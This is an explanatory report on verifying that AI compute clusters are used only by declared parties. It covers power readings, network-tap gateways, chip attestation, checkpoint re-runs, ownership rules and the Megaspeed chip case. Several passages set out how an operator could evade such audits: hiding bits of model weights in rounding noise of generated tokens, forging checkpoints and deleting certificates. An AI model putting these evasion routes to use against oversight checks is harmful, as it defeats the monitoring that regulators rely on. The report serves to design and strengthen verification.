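Physical signals are also a poor way to tell one kind of work from another. Ansari cites an estimate that training BLOOM, a language model, took about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. On the assumptions above, A's cluster uses 300,000 a day, so a second training run of that size would amount to about 1% of that. Ansari found no published study of how often power readings lead to a false alarm about AI training.

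Combining power with other measurements helps identify AI training. Classifiers trained on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a collection of records from a university cluster, identified it with 95% accuracy across ten model architectures. They used power and network traffic for the whole cluster, and processor and memory activity for individual machines. These tests took place under cooperative conditions, and Ansari points out that researchers have not systematically tested such classifiers on users who disguise their jobs. The method is of little use against A in any case, because A and B both train models and even a perfect classifier would label all their jobs as training.

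### Network taps

A network tap copies the data passing through a cable. It could sit between individual chips, between servers, or where the cluster connects to the outside world. Taps between chips would capture the most data, but those links carry terabytes a second, and Baker and colleagues think tapping them would require redesigning or modifying proprietary, cutting-edge hardware. Links between servers are slower, at around 100 gigabytes a second. A tap that stored everything would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds, depending on where it sat, so it would have to store only samples. Even with good samples, nobody yet knows how to confirm from the traffic that a cluster ran the declared program and nothing else.

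Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, avoid much of this difficulty by tapping only the outside links. Their "secure gateway device", which they proposed in June 2026, would work like this:

1. The device sits just inside the data centre, typically at a point where incoming traffic is already decrypted. Guards and inspections ensure that the cluster has no other connection.
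2. It overwrites the parts of each data packet's header in which the operator could hide a message, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing carries no message either.
3. It computes a hash of the contents. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the data changes, and from which nobody can in practice reconstruct the data.
4. Only the hashes go to the auditor. The operator keeps the data.
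5. Later the auditor picks some hashes at random. The operator has to send the matching data to a sealed facility, which checks it without showing it to the auditor.

The operator and the auditor don't have to trust each other's electronics. An optical splitter, essentially a fork in the glass fibre, gives the operator a copy of everything the device sends to the auditor, so the operator can confirm that it sends only hashes. To produce the random numbers in the packet headers, each party commits to a value before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two.

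If A leaves B's jobs out of its declarations, B's training data must still enter the cluster and B's finished model must still leave it. The auditor holds hashes of both transfers. If the auditor selects either transfer for checking, A must produce data that exposes the job or fail the check. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching an operator that misreports 0.1% of its records, regardless of total traffic.

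A might try to smuggle B's model out inside innocent traffic, and the widest remaining gap is in the text that a model generates for its users. Rounding can make two runs of the same model differ slightly, so a later check has to tolerate small deviations. The operator can use these deviations to hide about 0.1 bits in each token (a word or piece of a word). Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to get a one-terabyte model out in under three days. At the same rate per chip, A's 10,000 chips could leak 2 megabits a second, and a 200-gigabyte model would take about nine days. This is the worst case, with every chip serving users around the clock. Making the calculations exactly repeatable would close most of the gap. An operator could also send signals by faking hardware failures, but only at about a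 thousand bits a day.

The gateway makes it hard to get results out of a cluster but does not monitor the computing itself, so a hidden job could still succeed if its useful result is a single yes or no. Cankaya and colleagues have so far simulated the gateway in software, at about 39 megabits a second, whereas one link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. They argue that specialised hardware can reach 100 gigabits a second, because other researchers have built comparable packet-cleaning devices that do. They expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months.

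### Workload attestation

In workload attestation, a chip proves its identity and also signs a statement of what it ran. Baker and colleagues start from secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software. When loading a job, the operator declares where in memory the model and the data are. The system software checks the declaration against what the job does, and the chip signs a certificate of the result.

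A could delete the certificates for B's jobs. To prevent this, the chips could keep a running count of certificates where the operator can't alter it. Alternatively, each certificate could record the chip-hours it covers, and the auditor would add these up. With B's certificates gone, the sum would again be 5.04 million chip-hours out of 7.2 million, but the figures would come from the hardware instead of A's staff.

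An auditor can measure who uses a cluster without exposing business secrets. Chip designers including Nvidia have begun to offer Confidential Computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a program that all parties have approved. The auditor's test can run inside such a program and release only "pass" or "fail". The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this kind of protection for safety tests, in a pilot project with the AI developer Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined.

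This is difficult because the operator has the chips in its own building and unlimited time to attack them. Intel reported that researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's technologies of this kind in 2024. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component that had a high-level certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair hardware flaws after a chip has left the factory. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100 chips would cost $120 billion.

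A chip that only counted its own operations would be simpler. The H100 already has such counters, but Ansari considers them weak evidence when the chip's owner is hostile, because Nvidia designed them for debugging and software can reach them through the firmware. One proposal would spread 10,000 small metering circuits across each chip, taking up less than 1% of its area. Ansari says tamper-resistant metering is still at the research stage, with no working prototype, and cites an estimate that it would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to reach enough chips.

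### Re-running a sample

During training, developers regularly save the state of the model as a checkpoint. An auditor who has two successive checkpoints, along with the code and data used between them, can rerun the training from the first checkpoint and check whether it produces the second.

Suppose B uses all 10,000 chips for 7.2 hours a day, and A reports invented training of its own for those hours. Hourly checkpoints divide 30 days into 720 stretches, of which 216 are false. If an auditor picks nine stretches at random, there is a 96% chance that at least one is false. Repeating all nine takes 90,000 chip-hours, or 1.25% of the cluster's chip-hours that month. This would take seven and a half days on 500 chips of the same type, if the smaller cluster can run the job as efficiently. Repeating shorter pieces takes much less computation.

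A re-run also tests any claim by A that its jobs ran badly. If A's own work took only 70% of the time it claims, an hour in its log will take 42 minutes to re-run on equivalent hardware. To avoid this discrepancy, A would have to declare wasteful code and then explain why it was wasting so much of an expensive cluster.

An operator can try to forge checkpoints that pass the audit. It can join pieces of different training runs and present them as one, hoping the auditor doesn't check the joins. It can also write "training" code that merely overwrites the model with numbers computed beforehand. Baker and colleagues collect countermeasures. The operator might have to start from verifiably random weights and use the data in a verifiably random order, which prevents forgeries that depend on a carefully arranged sequence. The auditor can also test whether each checkpoint shows signs of having memorised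 the data it was just trained on, as a genuine one does. The few experiments so far support these defences, but a random order is impossible where the model generates its own training data as it learns.

Rounding is another obstacle. A computer that adds the same numbers in a different order gets slightly different last digits, so an honest re-run may not match exactly. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Cankaya argues that operators can solve this by keeping better records of the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how the job was divided among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya reports reproducing the rounding in software for Qwen3 4B, a small language model.

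The draft combines re-running the operator's work with taps on the outside links, for use between hostile states. The re-running happens in a sealed facility in the operator's building, so confidential data never leaves. The facility contains at least three small clusters: one that the operator trusts, one that the auditor trusts and one from a third party. All receive the same inputs, and no result leaves the room unless the clusters' results match. Within each cluster, a fast commercial machine repeats the work, and a much simpler device compares the outcome with the operator's claim. The fast machine never receives the claim, so it can't use it to produce a false match. Cankaya wants the system to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%.

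Many of the system's parts exist. Stock exchanges already use network taps to record trading, and arms-control researchers have built sealed devices that analyse a nuclear warhead and report only whether it passed. The complete system exists only as a design, which Cankaya published to invite objections. The design does not specify what should happen after a failed check. A mismatch can come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray, and the two sides would have to agree in advance how to tell these apart.

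Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the sealed room unnecessary. They let the operator prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the inputs. But they are slow. In one experiment that Cankaya cites, a single Nvidia A100 chip took 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. That may be fast enough for checking a sample. 300 such proofs would take one chip less than three days, and 300 checks have a 95% chance of finding a flaw that affects 1% of the records. The proofs also use whole-number arithmetic, which doesn't exactly reproduce the rounding on an AI chip.

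### Clusters that nobody declared

All these methods cover only clusters the auditor knows about. If A lets B use a second cluster, a certificate about the first 10,000 chips remains true, but a broader certificate that A shares no AI computing with anyone would be false. No meter or tap in the first building would reveal the sharing. Baker and colleagues observe that a cheat will choose the weakest part of the system, so the chance of detecting a violation is roughly the chance of detecting it there.

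*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for international AI agreements and finds that they focus mostly on facilities already under control. It predicts that the search for hidden facilities will fail first as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls. It reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Epoch AI attributed about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to a mixture of smaller and unknown owners. Knowing who owns the chips doesn't tell an inspector where they are. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. A hidden cluster of 3,000 chips, which would give B as much computing as its 30% share of A's, would need only about 3 megawatts.

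### Whose work it is

The safest way for A to hide B's training run is to record it as A's own project. The chip-hours then add up, and the power readings match the records. A can produce the data for every hash the auditor picks, and re-running the training from each checkpoint reproduces the next one. The certificate is still false even though every technical statement is correct, because B decided what ran and keeps the model.

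The checks described here can establish that particular code and data produced a particular model on these chips, but they provide much less evidence of who ordered it. For instance, the secure gateway hashes the contents of the traffic but not the connection data, so the hashes would prove that a model left the building but not where it went. Software in the sealed facility could search the code and data for signs of another company, but A and B can remove the obvious ones.

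As a countermeasure, Baker and colleagues suggest that every model in large-scale use should have a declared training history, which could help more than they claim. If B later offers its model to the public from its own monitored cluster, B has to declare where it trained the model, which exposes its use of A's chips. This works only if B's cluster falls under the same system and one auditor sees both sets of records. B could avoid this by having A run the finished model too.

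An auditor also needs records from several companies when a customer splits its work among cloud providers, because no single provider sees the total. Avellar and Grunewald therefore propose a platform where providers share usage data, modelled on the arrangements American financial institutions use to share signs of fraud. Ansari describes a lighter proposal, in which each provider counts a customer's chip-hours and issues a warning at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

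Customers have good reason to object to such a platform. Usage logs contain no code, but they show when a developer's large training runs start and end and how big they are. Some of the largest cloud providers develop AI models themselves, so a start-up's logs would go to its competitors. Avellar and Grunewald call the audits "relatively invasive" and suggest limiting them to heavy users in places where the risk of forbidden uses is high. Baker and colleagues warn more generally that verification can concentrate information and power, and they would exempt smaller users from it.

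Most of the objection no longer applies if providers report to a neutral body instead of to each other. To enforce a limit, this body needs only an identifier and a total for each large customer, not job times or model names, and it need not tell one provider who another's customers are. But it can only add up accounts that it knows belong to the same customer. If a customer opens accounts through separate companies, the body will treat the companies as unrelated customers, each within the limit, until somebody finds out who owns them.

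## Parents, affiliates and front companies

A certificate that excludes a company from a cluster does little if the company can still rent chips there under another name. Suppose developer B can't rent chips because it is on the operator's list of excluded parties. A few weeks later, C, a newly founded Singapore company, asks for the same number of chips and states that it is independent of B. This is true only if B owns no more of C than the certificate allows and can't decide what C does with the chips. A list of shareholders helps to check ownership, but control may depend on contracts that C has no duty to publish.

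### The people behind a company

Suppose C's only shareholder is another Singapore company, D. A local accountant is registered as D's owner, but he has agreed to hold the shares for a businesswoman in Shenzhen and to vote as she tells him. The accountant is a nominee, someone listed as an owner or director on another person's behalf. The businesswoman is the beneficial owner, the person who really owns both companies. C and D are affiliates, which generally means that one company owns or controls the other, or that the same person owns or controls both. Laws differ on how strong the link has to be.

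D is C's ultimate parent, since only people are above it in the chain. A rule based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters may therefore point to Singapore. But a company's headquarters is where its senior managers run it from, so if the businesswoman makes all of D's decisions, its headquarters is arguably in Shenzhen. The place of registration is often a poor guide. Alibaba Group Holding, the parent of the Chinese technology group, is incorporated in the Cayman Islands but has its headquarters in China.

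An ordinary subsidiary acts openly for its parent. It names the parent in its accounts, and a seller can ask the parent for more information. A front company hides whom it acts for. It may be a shell company, which has no staff or business of its own, but some fronts have real offices, employees and customers, which makes them more convincing. Many shells are lawful, such as a company that exists to own one ship.

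To tell a front from an honest buyer, a seller can ask whether the order fits the buyer's business, where the money comes from, and who would bear the loss if the chips sat idle. A property company, like the alleged buyer in the Tampa case, has no obvious reason to want AI servers. When the buyer is a cloud company, which would obviously want them, the seller learns more by asking about the money than about the line of business.

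### Counting to 50%

The best-known ownership test is the 50% rule of the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the part of the US Treasury that administers financial sanctions. Americans may not deal with people or companies whose property OFAC has blocked. The rule generally extends this ban to any company in which one or more blocked persons own at least half, directly or indirectly, even if the company itself is not on any list.

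The rule applies to each level of ownership in turn. If a blocked person P owns 50% of company X, the rule covers X, and X's holdings in other companies then count in full. If X owns 50% of company Y, the rule covers Y too, although P is entitled to only a quarter of Y's profits. If Y owns 50% of a third company, P's share falls to 12.5%, but the rule still applies. If P owns only 49% of X, however, that stake does not bring X, or the companies X owns, under the rule.

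| Holdings | P's economic share of Y | Does the 50% rule cover Y? |
|---|---|---|
| P owns 50% of X, and X owns 50% of Y | 25% | Yes |
| P owns 49% of X, and X owns all of Y | 49% | No |
| P owns 30% of Y directly, and 49% of X, which owns 51% of Y | 55% | No |
| P owns 35% of Y, and another blocked person owns 15% | 35% | Yes |
| P owns 49% of Y and has a contract to run it | 49% | Not by the percentage alone |

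In the third row, P would receive more than half of Y's profits, but X's stake is not counted because X itself is not covered, so P has only 30% under the rule. This looks arbitrary, and an excluded owner who knows the rule can get below the threshold by selling a few shares to a friend. The advantage is that anyone with the shareholder lists can apply the rule and get the same answer. A test of real influence would be harder to evade but much harder for a seller to apply before a shipment leaves.

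### The Affiliates Rule

Until 2025, BIS used a looser test for its Entity List, which exempted companies that were "legally distinct" from the listed one. The restrictions applied to a listed company's branches, even those with a different name, because they were not legally distinct. But a seller could supply a subsidiary with its own legal personality, even one the listed company wholly owned, unless BIS had listed it separately. A listed company could set up a new subsidiary faster than BIS could write a rule to list it.

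The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities*, known as the Affiliates Rule, replaced this test with OFAC's 50% ownership threshold at the end of September 2025. It covers foreign companies at least 50% owned, in total, by parties on the Entity List, the list of military end users or certain sanctions lists. In one of BIS's examples, a firm is covered because one listed company owns 35% of it and another owns 15%, and the stricter of the two owners' licence terms applies. BIS chose 50% partly because exporters already did the same calculation for OFAC, and it invited comments on whether the threshold should be lower.

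The rule depends on ownership, not control, as The National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* points out. If listed parties run a company through board seats or management rights but own less than half of it, the restrictions do not apply automatically. However, BIS called a significant minority stake or a shared board member a red flag, and it can still list any company by name. If a seller knows that a listed party owns part of a buyer but can't find out how much, the seller must establish the size of the stake, apply for a licence or find an exception before shipping. Sellers are liable even for honest mistakes about ownership.

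The rule had been in force for about six weeks when the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) suspended it for a year from 10 November 2025, as part of a trade agreement with China. On 9 November 2026, a day before the rule was due to return, BIS extended the suspension through 10 January 2027, according to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). The National Law Review gives 10 January as the day the rule takes effect, so a cautious exporter would be ready by then. BIS has not changed the rule's text. The new date matches the end of the extended trade truce, so the rule's return may depend on diplomacy.

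Until then, the old test applies to the Entity List. The gap this leaves for advanced AI chips is smaller than it seems, because the 2023 rule on headquarters and ultimate parents already covers a Chinese company's wholly owned subsidiary in Malaysia. The Affiliates Rule would add the most coverage for companies with no single parent. Suppose three Chinese companies on the Entity List each own 17% of a Malaysian operator and local investors own the rest. None of the three is obviously its parent, but the Affiliates Rule would cover the operator because together they own 51%.

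The November 2026 rule on remote access applies a broader test than a percentage. The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) explains that suppliers must learn enough about a foreign data centre's customers to recognise direct or indirect relationships of "ownership or control" with the restricted countries. If the data centre refuses or cannot provide the information, the law treats the supplier as knowing that it needs a licence. However, a complete, well-documented but false answer does not trigger this presumption.

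### Control by contract

In the CFIUS example of the fund with 7% of the votes, a right to end contracts was enough for control. Loans and options can have the same effect. Suppose company E owns 10% of an operator that has $100 million worth of chips. E has lent the operator $90 million of the price, repayable whenever E asks, and holds an option to buy another 45% of the shares for one dollar. E is a small investor by the percentage test, but if the operator refuses to run E's jobs, E can demand repayment and force a sale of the chips, or use the option and replace the managers.

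This lender, E, is in a much stronger position than a bank that can seize a data centre only after a default, because E doesn't have to wait for one. The operator's managers will probably consider E's wishes without being told to, so an auditor who looks for instructions from E may find none.

| Arrangement | How it can give control | Documents that reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Loan or large customer deposit | The creditor can demand repayment, or has a right to approve tenants | Loan or service agreement; notes to the accounts; the public register of charges, where a country has one |
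| Option on shares | The holder can become the majority owner at a price fixed in advance | Option agreement; shareholders' agreement; sometimes the notes to the accounts |
| Exclusive supply | The company can't work without one partner's chips, power or customers | Supply contract; purchase records showing a single source |
| Licence for software or technology | The licensor can stop the cluster by ending the licence | Licence agreement, especially the clauses on termination |
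| Board and veto rights | An investor appoints directors or blocks the budget | Articles of association, which are often public; shareholders' agreement, which usually isn't |
| Management contract | An outside firm runs the cluster day to day | Service agreement; the list of administrator accounts |

None of these arrangements is suspicious in itself. Banks ask for security, and investors ask for board seats. Alibaba's Cayman parent relies on contracts for its rights to the profits of the Chinese business. Many Chinese internet companies use such contracts because China limits foreign ownership in their industry, and they disclose the contracts to shareholders.

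A company that gets its funding, its chips and all its revenue from the same partner can hardly act against that partner's wishes. It is less dependent if each comes from a different partner, because it could then survive losing any one of them. A list of shareholders would not reveal this difference. If the signer of a certificate of independence has to list its lenders, option holders and largest customers along with its shareholders, the authority has a chance to notice the same name recurring.

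### Megaspeed

The most prominent dispute about a chip buyer's independence concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power on Nvidia hardware. US authorities have been investigating since 2024 whether it helped Chinese companies get around the export controls. Singapore's police are investigating possible breaches of domestic law. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and International Business Times' *Megaspeed International* reported in November 2026 that no charges against it were public.

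Megaspeed's founders registered it in 2015 as 7Road International, and it took its current name in March 2023, according to Khaleej Times' *What is Megaspeed?* (2026), which draws on Reuters. A gaming company in Shenzhen is also called 7Road. *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, by Shilov, cites a New York Times investigation that describes 7Road as backed by state investors and Megaspeed as its offshore offshoot. Nvidia has denied that Megaspeed has ties to China.

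Megaspeed's registered owner is now Swiftdata, a Singapore company founded in October 2023. The two companies share a director and a secretary. A seller can learn from the register that Swiftdata owns Megaspeed, but would still have to find out who is behind Swiftdata. When Straits Times reporters visited Swiftdata's registered address in November 2026, they found what appeared to be an interior-design firm, whose co-founder denied knowing either company. This proves little, because small companies often register at an address where they do no business, but it gives a seller a reason to ask where the owner of a multibillion-dollar chip buyer operates.

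The list of directors was also an unreliable guide to who ran Megaspeed. Alice Huang was a director from March to November 2023, according to the corporate records cited in Business Today's *Alibaba funding, Singapore base, $4 billion Nvidia chips*. A check of the current directors in 2024 would have missed her, although Shilov describes her as leading the company that year. Megaspeed has said that she left in August 2025, but her role after she stopped being a director remains unclear.

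Megaspeed's accounts show that its assets grew from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024. Its revenue rose from zero to $294 million over the same period, but its 2024 cash-flow statement records only $844,555 spent on investing activities. Megaspeed must therefore have financed most of the growth in some other way, such as supplier credit or money from customers.

Reuters has since reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) reports that they total $13.3 billion (16.7 billion Singapore dollars). Some of the largest involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's purchasing company in Singapore. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals* describes a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and an order of $1.52 billion for another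 440. Both amended an existing agreement for computing services, so Apex was to rent the machines.

Both amounts come to about $3.45 million per system. If the second is the price of the equipment, the deposit in the first covered almost the whole cost of the machines. A customer that advances the full price of the hardware bears much of an owner's financial risk, whatever the contract calls the payment. Megaspeed could then have grown very fast with little money of its own, and Alibaba would have had strong leverage over it without owning a share. This inference depends on the accuracy of the two entries, and Reuters' summary does not itemize what the second one paid for.

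Malaysian filings also link Megaspeed to Apex. In June 2024, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, pledged computer equipment, network equipment and intellectual property to Apex, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S'pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*. Apex has a claim on these assets if Speedmatrix fails to meet certain obligations. The pledge was still active on 11 November 2026. Culper Research, a short seller, had drawn attention to the pledge in May and alleged that Alibaba may have financed Megaspeed's chip purchases through Apex. Culper stood to gain from a fall in Nvidia's share price, which is a reason to distrust its conclusions but not the filings.

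The $13.3 billion total overstates what Megaspeed bought. It includes deposits, loans and linked transactions, according to The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), and about $300 million of agreements between Megaspeed's own subsidiaries in Singapore and Malaysia. The New York Times had put the chip purchases at about $2 billion. Mint notes that the records do not establish who the final users were, whether Chinese companies used the chips remotely, or whether anyone shipped them to China.

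The documents are much better evidence about money than about smuggling. They also do not show that Apex is a front, since its filings name Alibaba as its ultimate owner. If Apex only rented chips in Malaysia for Alibaba, whether the deal was legal depends on BIS's disputed reading of the 2023 rule, and the deposits would be relevant evidence that Alibaba was the real purchaser.

On 12 November 2026, Megaspeed announced that a US law firm would take a full inventory of its chips and check its compliance with export controls. An inventory can establish whether the chips are still there, but not who used them. On 23 November, the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over concerns about possible diversion. Alibaba disputes the decision and says Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions.

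Megaspeed owns seven subsidiaries in five countries. If BIS put only the parent on the Entity List, the listing does not automatically cover its subsidiary Speedmatrix, which is a legally distinct company. The suspended Affiliates Rule would extend the listing to Speedmatrix automatically. This matters less for advanced chips, because shipments to such a company in Malaysia now need a licence anyway.

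The case also led to a brief change at the top of Nvidia. ITPro's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns* reports that Huang, the chief executive, admitted to an affair with Alice Huang, who is not related to him, and resigned on 12 November. *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026), published by Fortune, reports that the board reinstated him unanimously on 23 November. According to *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026), President Trump said the government had no evidence of unlawful conduct by him.

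Nvidia said independent directors would complete their investigation of reports that a foreign intelligence effort had targeted Huang. It has also set up a board committee on national security and export controls and is looking for a chief compliance officer. The personal tie matters because a seller's own people decide whether a customer's red flags have an innocent explanation. The US government and Nvidia are examining whether the relationship facilitated any deal.

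### How easy it is to get an anonymous company

Megaspeed has audited accounts and has been covered in the press. An excluded buyer that wants to leave fewer traces can ask a corporate service provider, a firm that forms companies for clients, to set up a new company. International standards against money laundering require someone to identify the company's real owner, and in practice this duty often falls on the provider.

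In a field experiment called *Global Shell Games*, published in 2012 and expanded into a book in 2014, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether providers comply. Posing as consultants who wanted a company with as little disclosure as possible, they sent more than 7,400 emails to more than 3,700 providers in 182 countries. Some emails came from an unremarkable customer in a low-risk country, while in others the sender's nationality and work suggested corruption or the financing of terrorism. Other versions mentioned the international rules or offered to pay extra for confidentiality. Because the researchers assigned the versions at random, differences between the groups of replies can be attributed to the wording.

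Providers did not ask for proper identification in 48% of the replies, and in 22% they did not ask for any identity document. Providers in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding providers of the rules did not make them more careful, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering to pay extra made them ask for certified documents less often. Providers were warier of the apparent terrorist financiers, but often took little notice of signs of corruption.

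A customer can keep approaching providers until one asks for no documents, so checks that work most of the time are not enough at this stage. If 22% of replies include no request for documents and providers act independently, the chance that at least one of ten replies includes no such request is 1 − 0.78¹⁰, or about 92%.

The experiment is limited evidence about chip purchases. The percentages cover only providers that replied, and some of these might have asked for a passport before completing the work. Many countries have also tightened their laws since 2012. Besides an anonymous company, a buyer of AI servers needs a bank, a great deal of money and, if anyone checks, a building with enough electricity. An anonymous company is therefore more useful for ordering 20 servers from a small reseller than for ordering 2,000 from the manufacturer.

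Company registers don't supply the information that providers fail to ask for. They mostly record what companies file, and a nominee's name looks like any other. Laws that require companies to name their beneficial owners usually set a threshold. In Britain, for example, a shareholder must be registered as a person with significant control if they hold more than 25% of the shares or votes, or have significant control by other means. Five partners with 20% each fall below that percentage, and the register will show any agreement between them only if they disclose it. When a chain of ownership runs through several countries, the difficulty of tracing it depends on the most secretive one.

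### What enhanced customer checks can find

In ordinary know-your-customer checks, chip sellers mostly collect documents from the buyer that give details such as its address, date of incorporation, declared affiliations and accounts. Some sellers also compare these with the local register. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS require more in high-risk cases, for instance when an order doesn't fit the buyer's business. The seller would obtain the full ownership structure with percentages, the names of directors and large shareholders, the intended use and the addresses of the data centres. It would screen all of this against the US restriction lists, using commercial platforms that search corporate filings for hidden links. It would then certify to BIS on a signed form that it had verified the beneficial owners and resolved any red flags.

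Such checks could have turned up much of what reporters later published about Megaspeed, including the former name, the newly founded parent, the lack of revenue in 2023 and the pledge to Apex. Each of these facts is a reason to ask questions, but Nvidia could not have learned from them who would use the chips, because the rental agreements were in the buyer's own files.

Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as "medium". A platform can find only the links in its data, so incomplete or outdated records help the buyers who take the most trouble to conceal themselves. The check also happens before the sale, so the form on file goes out of date if an excluded company later buys the customer or lends it money. Avellar and Grunewald rate comparing the declared use with the buyer's line of business as "low", because a sophisticated actor can set up or buy a company whose business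 would justify the order.

Thorough checks also produce false alarms. Suppose, with invented rates, that a seller screens 1,000 customers, ten of which are fronts, and the checks flag 60% of the fronts and 5% of the honest customers. The seller must then investigate six fronts and about 50 honest customers, so only about one flagged customer in nine is a front. Any search for something rare has this problem. New companies with foreign investors and plans for rapid growth are common in the AI industry, and a salesperson will be able to offer an innocent explanation for most of them.

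An independent reviewer could test whether the seller accepted such explanations too easily. Avellar and Grunewald propose compliance audits in which accredited auditors would review the seller's files and a BIS platform would compare the reports with licences and shipping records. The platform would flag a gap if a customer had received more chips than a set threshold and the seller had filed no report on that customer. This would catch a seller that avoids asking questions, but would miss one that asked them all and believed a forged answer, unless the auditor checked with someone other than the buyer, such as the bank that sent the money.

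## Exclusive control over staff and facilities

A developer can pass every ownership test and still take daily instructions from an excluded company if that company's people run the developer's cluster or work in its offices. An authority may therefore want a certificate to cover staff and buildings as well as chips. Such a certificate is harder to check, mainly because auditors can't add up people's work the way they add up chip-hours.

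If developer A gives developer B an hour on a chip, A can't use that hour itself. But an engineer who fixes a fault in A's training program can explain the fix to B, and then both companies have that knowledge. Harack, Trager and colleagues point out in *Verification for International AI Governance* that computing power is finite, so every declared use that a verifier confirms leaves less room for hidden ones. They consider staff harder to govern than hardware, because a state can give a credible account of what a particular team does but can hardly prove that no other team exists. Companies have the same difficulty, since A can introduce its 200 engineers to an auditor without showing that nobody else works for it.

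People also have rights that chips lack, so an engineer can resign and join B tomorrow. California, where many AI developers have their offices, does not enforce most contract clauses that would forbid this. "Exclusive control over staff" can therefore sensibly mean only that, for a stated period, no excluded party directs the work of the signer's staff or receives the results.

### Who employs, who directs and who benefits

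The legal employer signs the employment contract and pays the wages. Someone else may direct the work by setting the tasks and deciding whether they are finished, and another party may receive the results, such as code, a trained model or advice. A payroll list looks like good evidence of control because in an ordinary job one company has all three roles.

Suppose A certifies that its staff work only for A and that nobody from B works on A's cluster. The answer in the last column depends on more than who pays the workers.

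| Arrangement | Legal employer | Who directs the work | Who receives the results | Is the certificate true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lends B an engineer for a year | A | B | B | No |
| B lends A an engineer, who works on A's cluster | B | A | A, though the engineer later takes what she learned back to B | No |
| An agency supplies A with a programmer | The agency | A | A | Yes, unless the programmer also works for B |
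| One executive holds posts at A and B | Both | Largely the executive | Both | No |
| An outside firm administers A's cluster | The firm | A, under a service contract | A | Yes, if the firm takes no instructions from B about the cluster |

Lending an employee to another company, called secondment, is common and usually innocent. A chip designer may send an engineer to a customer for six months to get a new cluster running. In the second row, A directs the engineer and benefits from her work, so B has no control over A's cluster through her. The certificate is false only because A promised that nobody from B would work there. A more careful signer would have listed her by name and stated what she may do.

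US security rules for defence contractors, published on eCFR, already require a contractor that uses a consultant to treat the consultant as its own employee for security purposes, because the contractor consumes the consultant's services. A certificate about AI staff could apply the same principle and cover everyone whose work the signer directs, regardless of who pays them.

Exclusive control over staff is hardest to certify when two companies share an executive. A timesheet can show that she worked for company A on Monday and company B on Tuesday, but if she postponed A's largest training run on Monday, it can't show which company she meant to benefit. An auditor could check the certificate only if it ruled out shared posts altogether, or at least kept shared executives out of decisions about the cluster.

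Outside administrators have technical control of A's cluster but don't decide what it is used for. If their firm also runs B's clusters, one technician may hold passwords to both companies' systems. B still doesn't control A's cluster, but it might need to persuade only one person to get access. A can reduce this risk by requiring the firm to assign different technicians to each client, and an auditor can check this by comparing the account lists.

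### Landlords, operators, tenants and subtenants

Many AI developers keep their machines in buildings they don't own. In a colocation data centre, customers install their own servers and pay for space, power and cooling. The landlord owns the building, and the operator runs the power, cooling and security. A tenant rents an area, often a locked cage, and a subtenant takes over part of the tenant's space or machines. One company may fill several of these roles.

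| Party | What it controls | What it can normally see | What it normally can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord | The building and the lease | Who rents the building | Who uses individual machines |
| Operator | Power, cooling and entry | Deliveries, visitors, electricity use, cable connections | Accounts and programs on the tenant's machines |
| Tenant | Its machines and their administrator accounts | Which accounts run jobs and when | Who stands behind a customer's account |
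| Subtenant | The machines or hours it has taken over | Its own jobs | The tenant's other customers |

Suppose a tenant has 1,600 chips in 200 servers. At the earlier estimate of 10 kilowatts per server, the servers draw about 2 megawatts when busy. The operator would notice if half the servers left or if technicians from another company began to visit. But if the tenant let B use the chips over the network for 30% of the hours, the operator would see the same cage and cable and much the same electricity bill. It might record how much data passes through the cable, but encryption would normally hide the contents.

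Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls and AI Use Restrictions in Data Center Operations* warns that operators that only house other people's servers may no longer be safe in assuming that export controls don't concern them, because the controls stay with a chip permanently and a host may be liable for restricted chips or users that come in through a tenant or subtenant. The law firm advises hosts to ask who owns the chips, who has access to them and under which export licence they arrived. It also advises them to review visitor logs, badges and identity checks on contractors, and to use leases that oblige the tenant to follow US law and let the host end the lease if the tenant does not.

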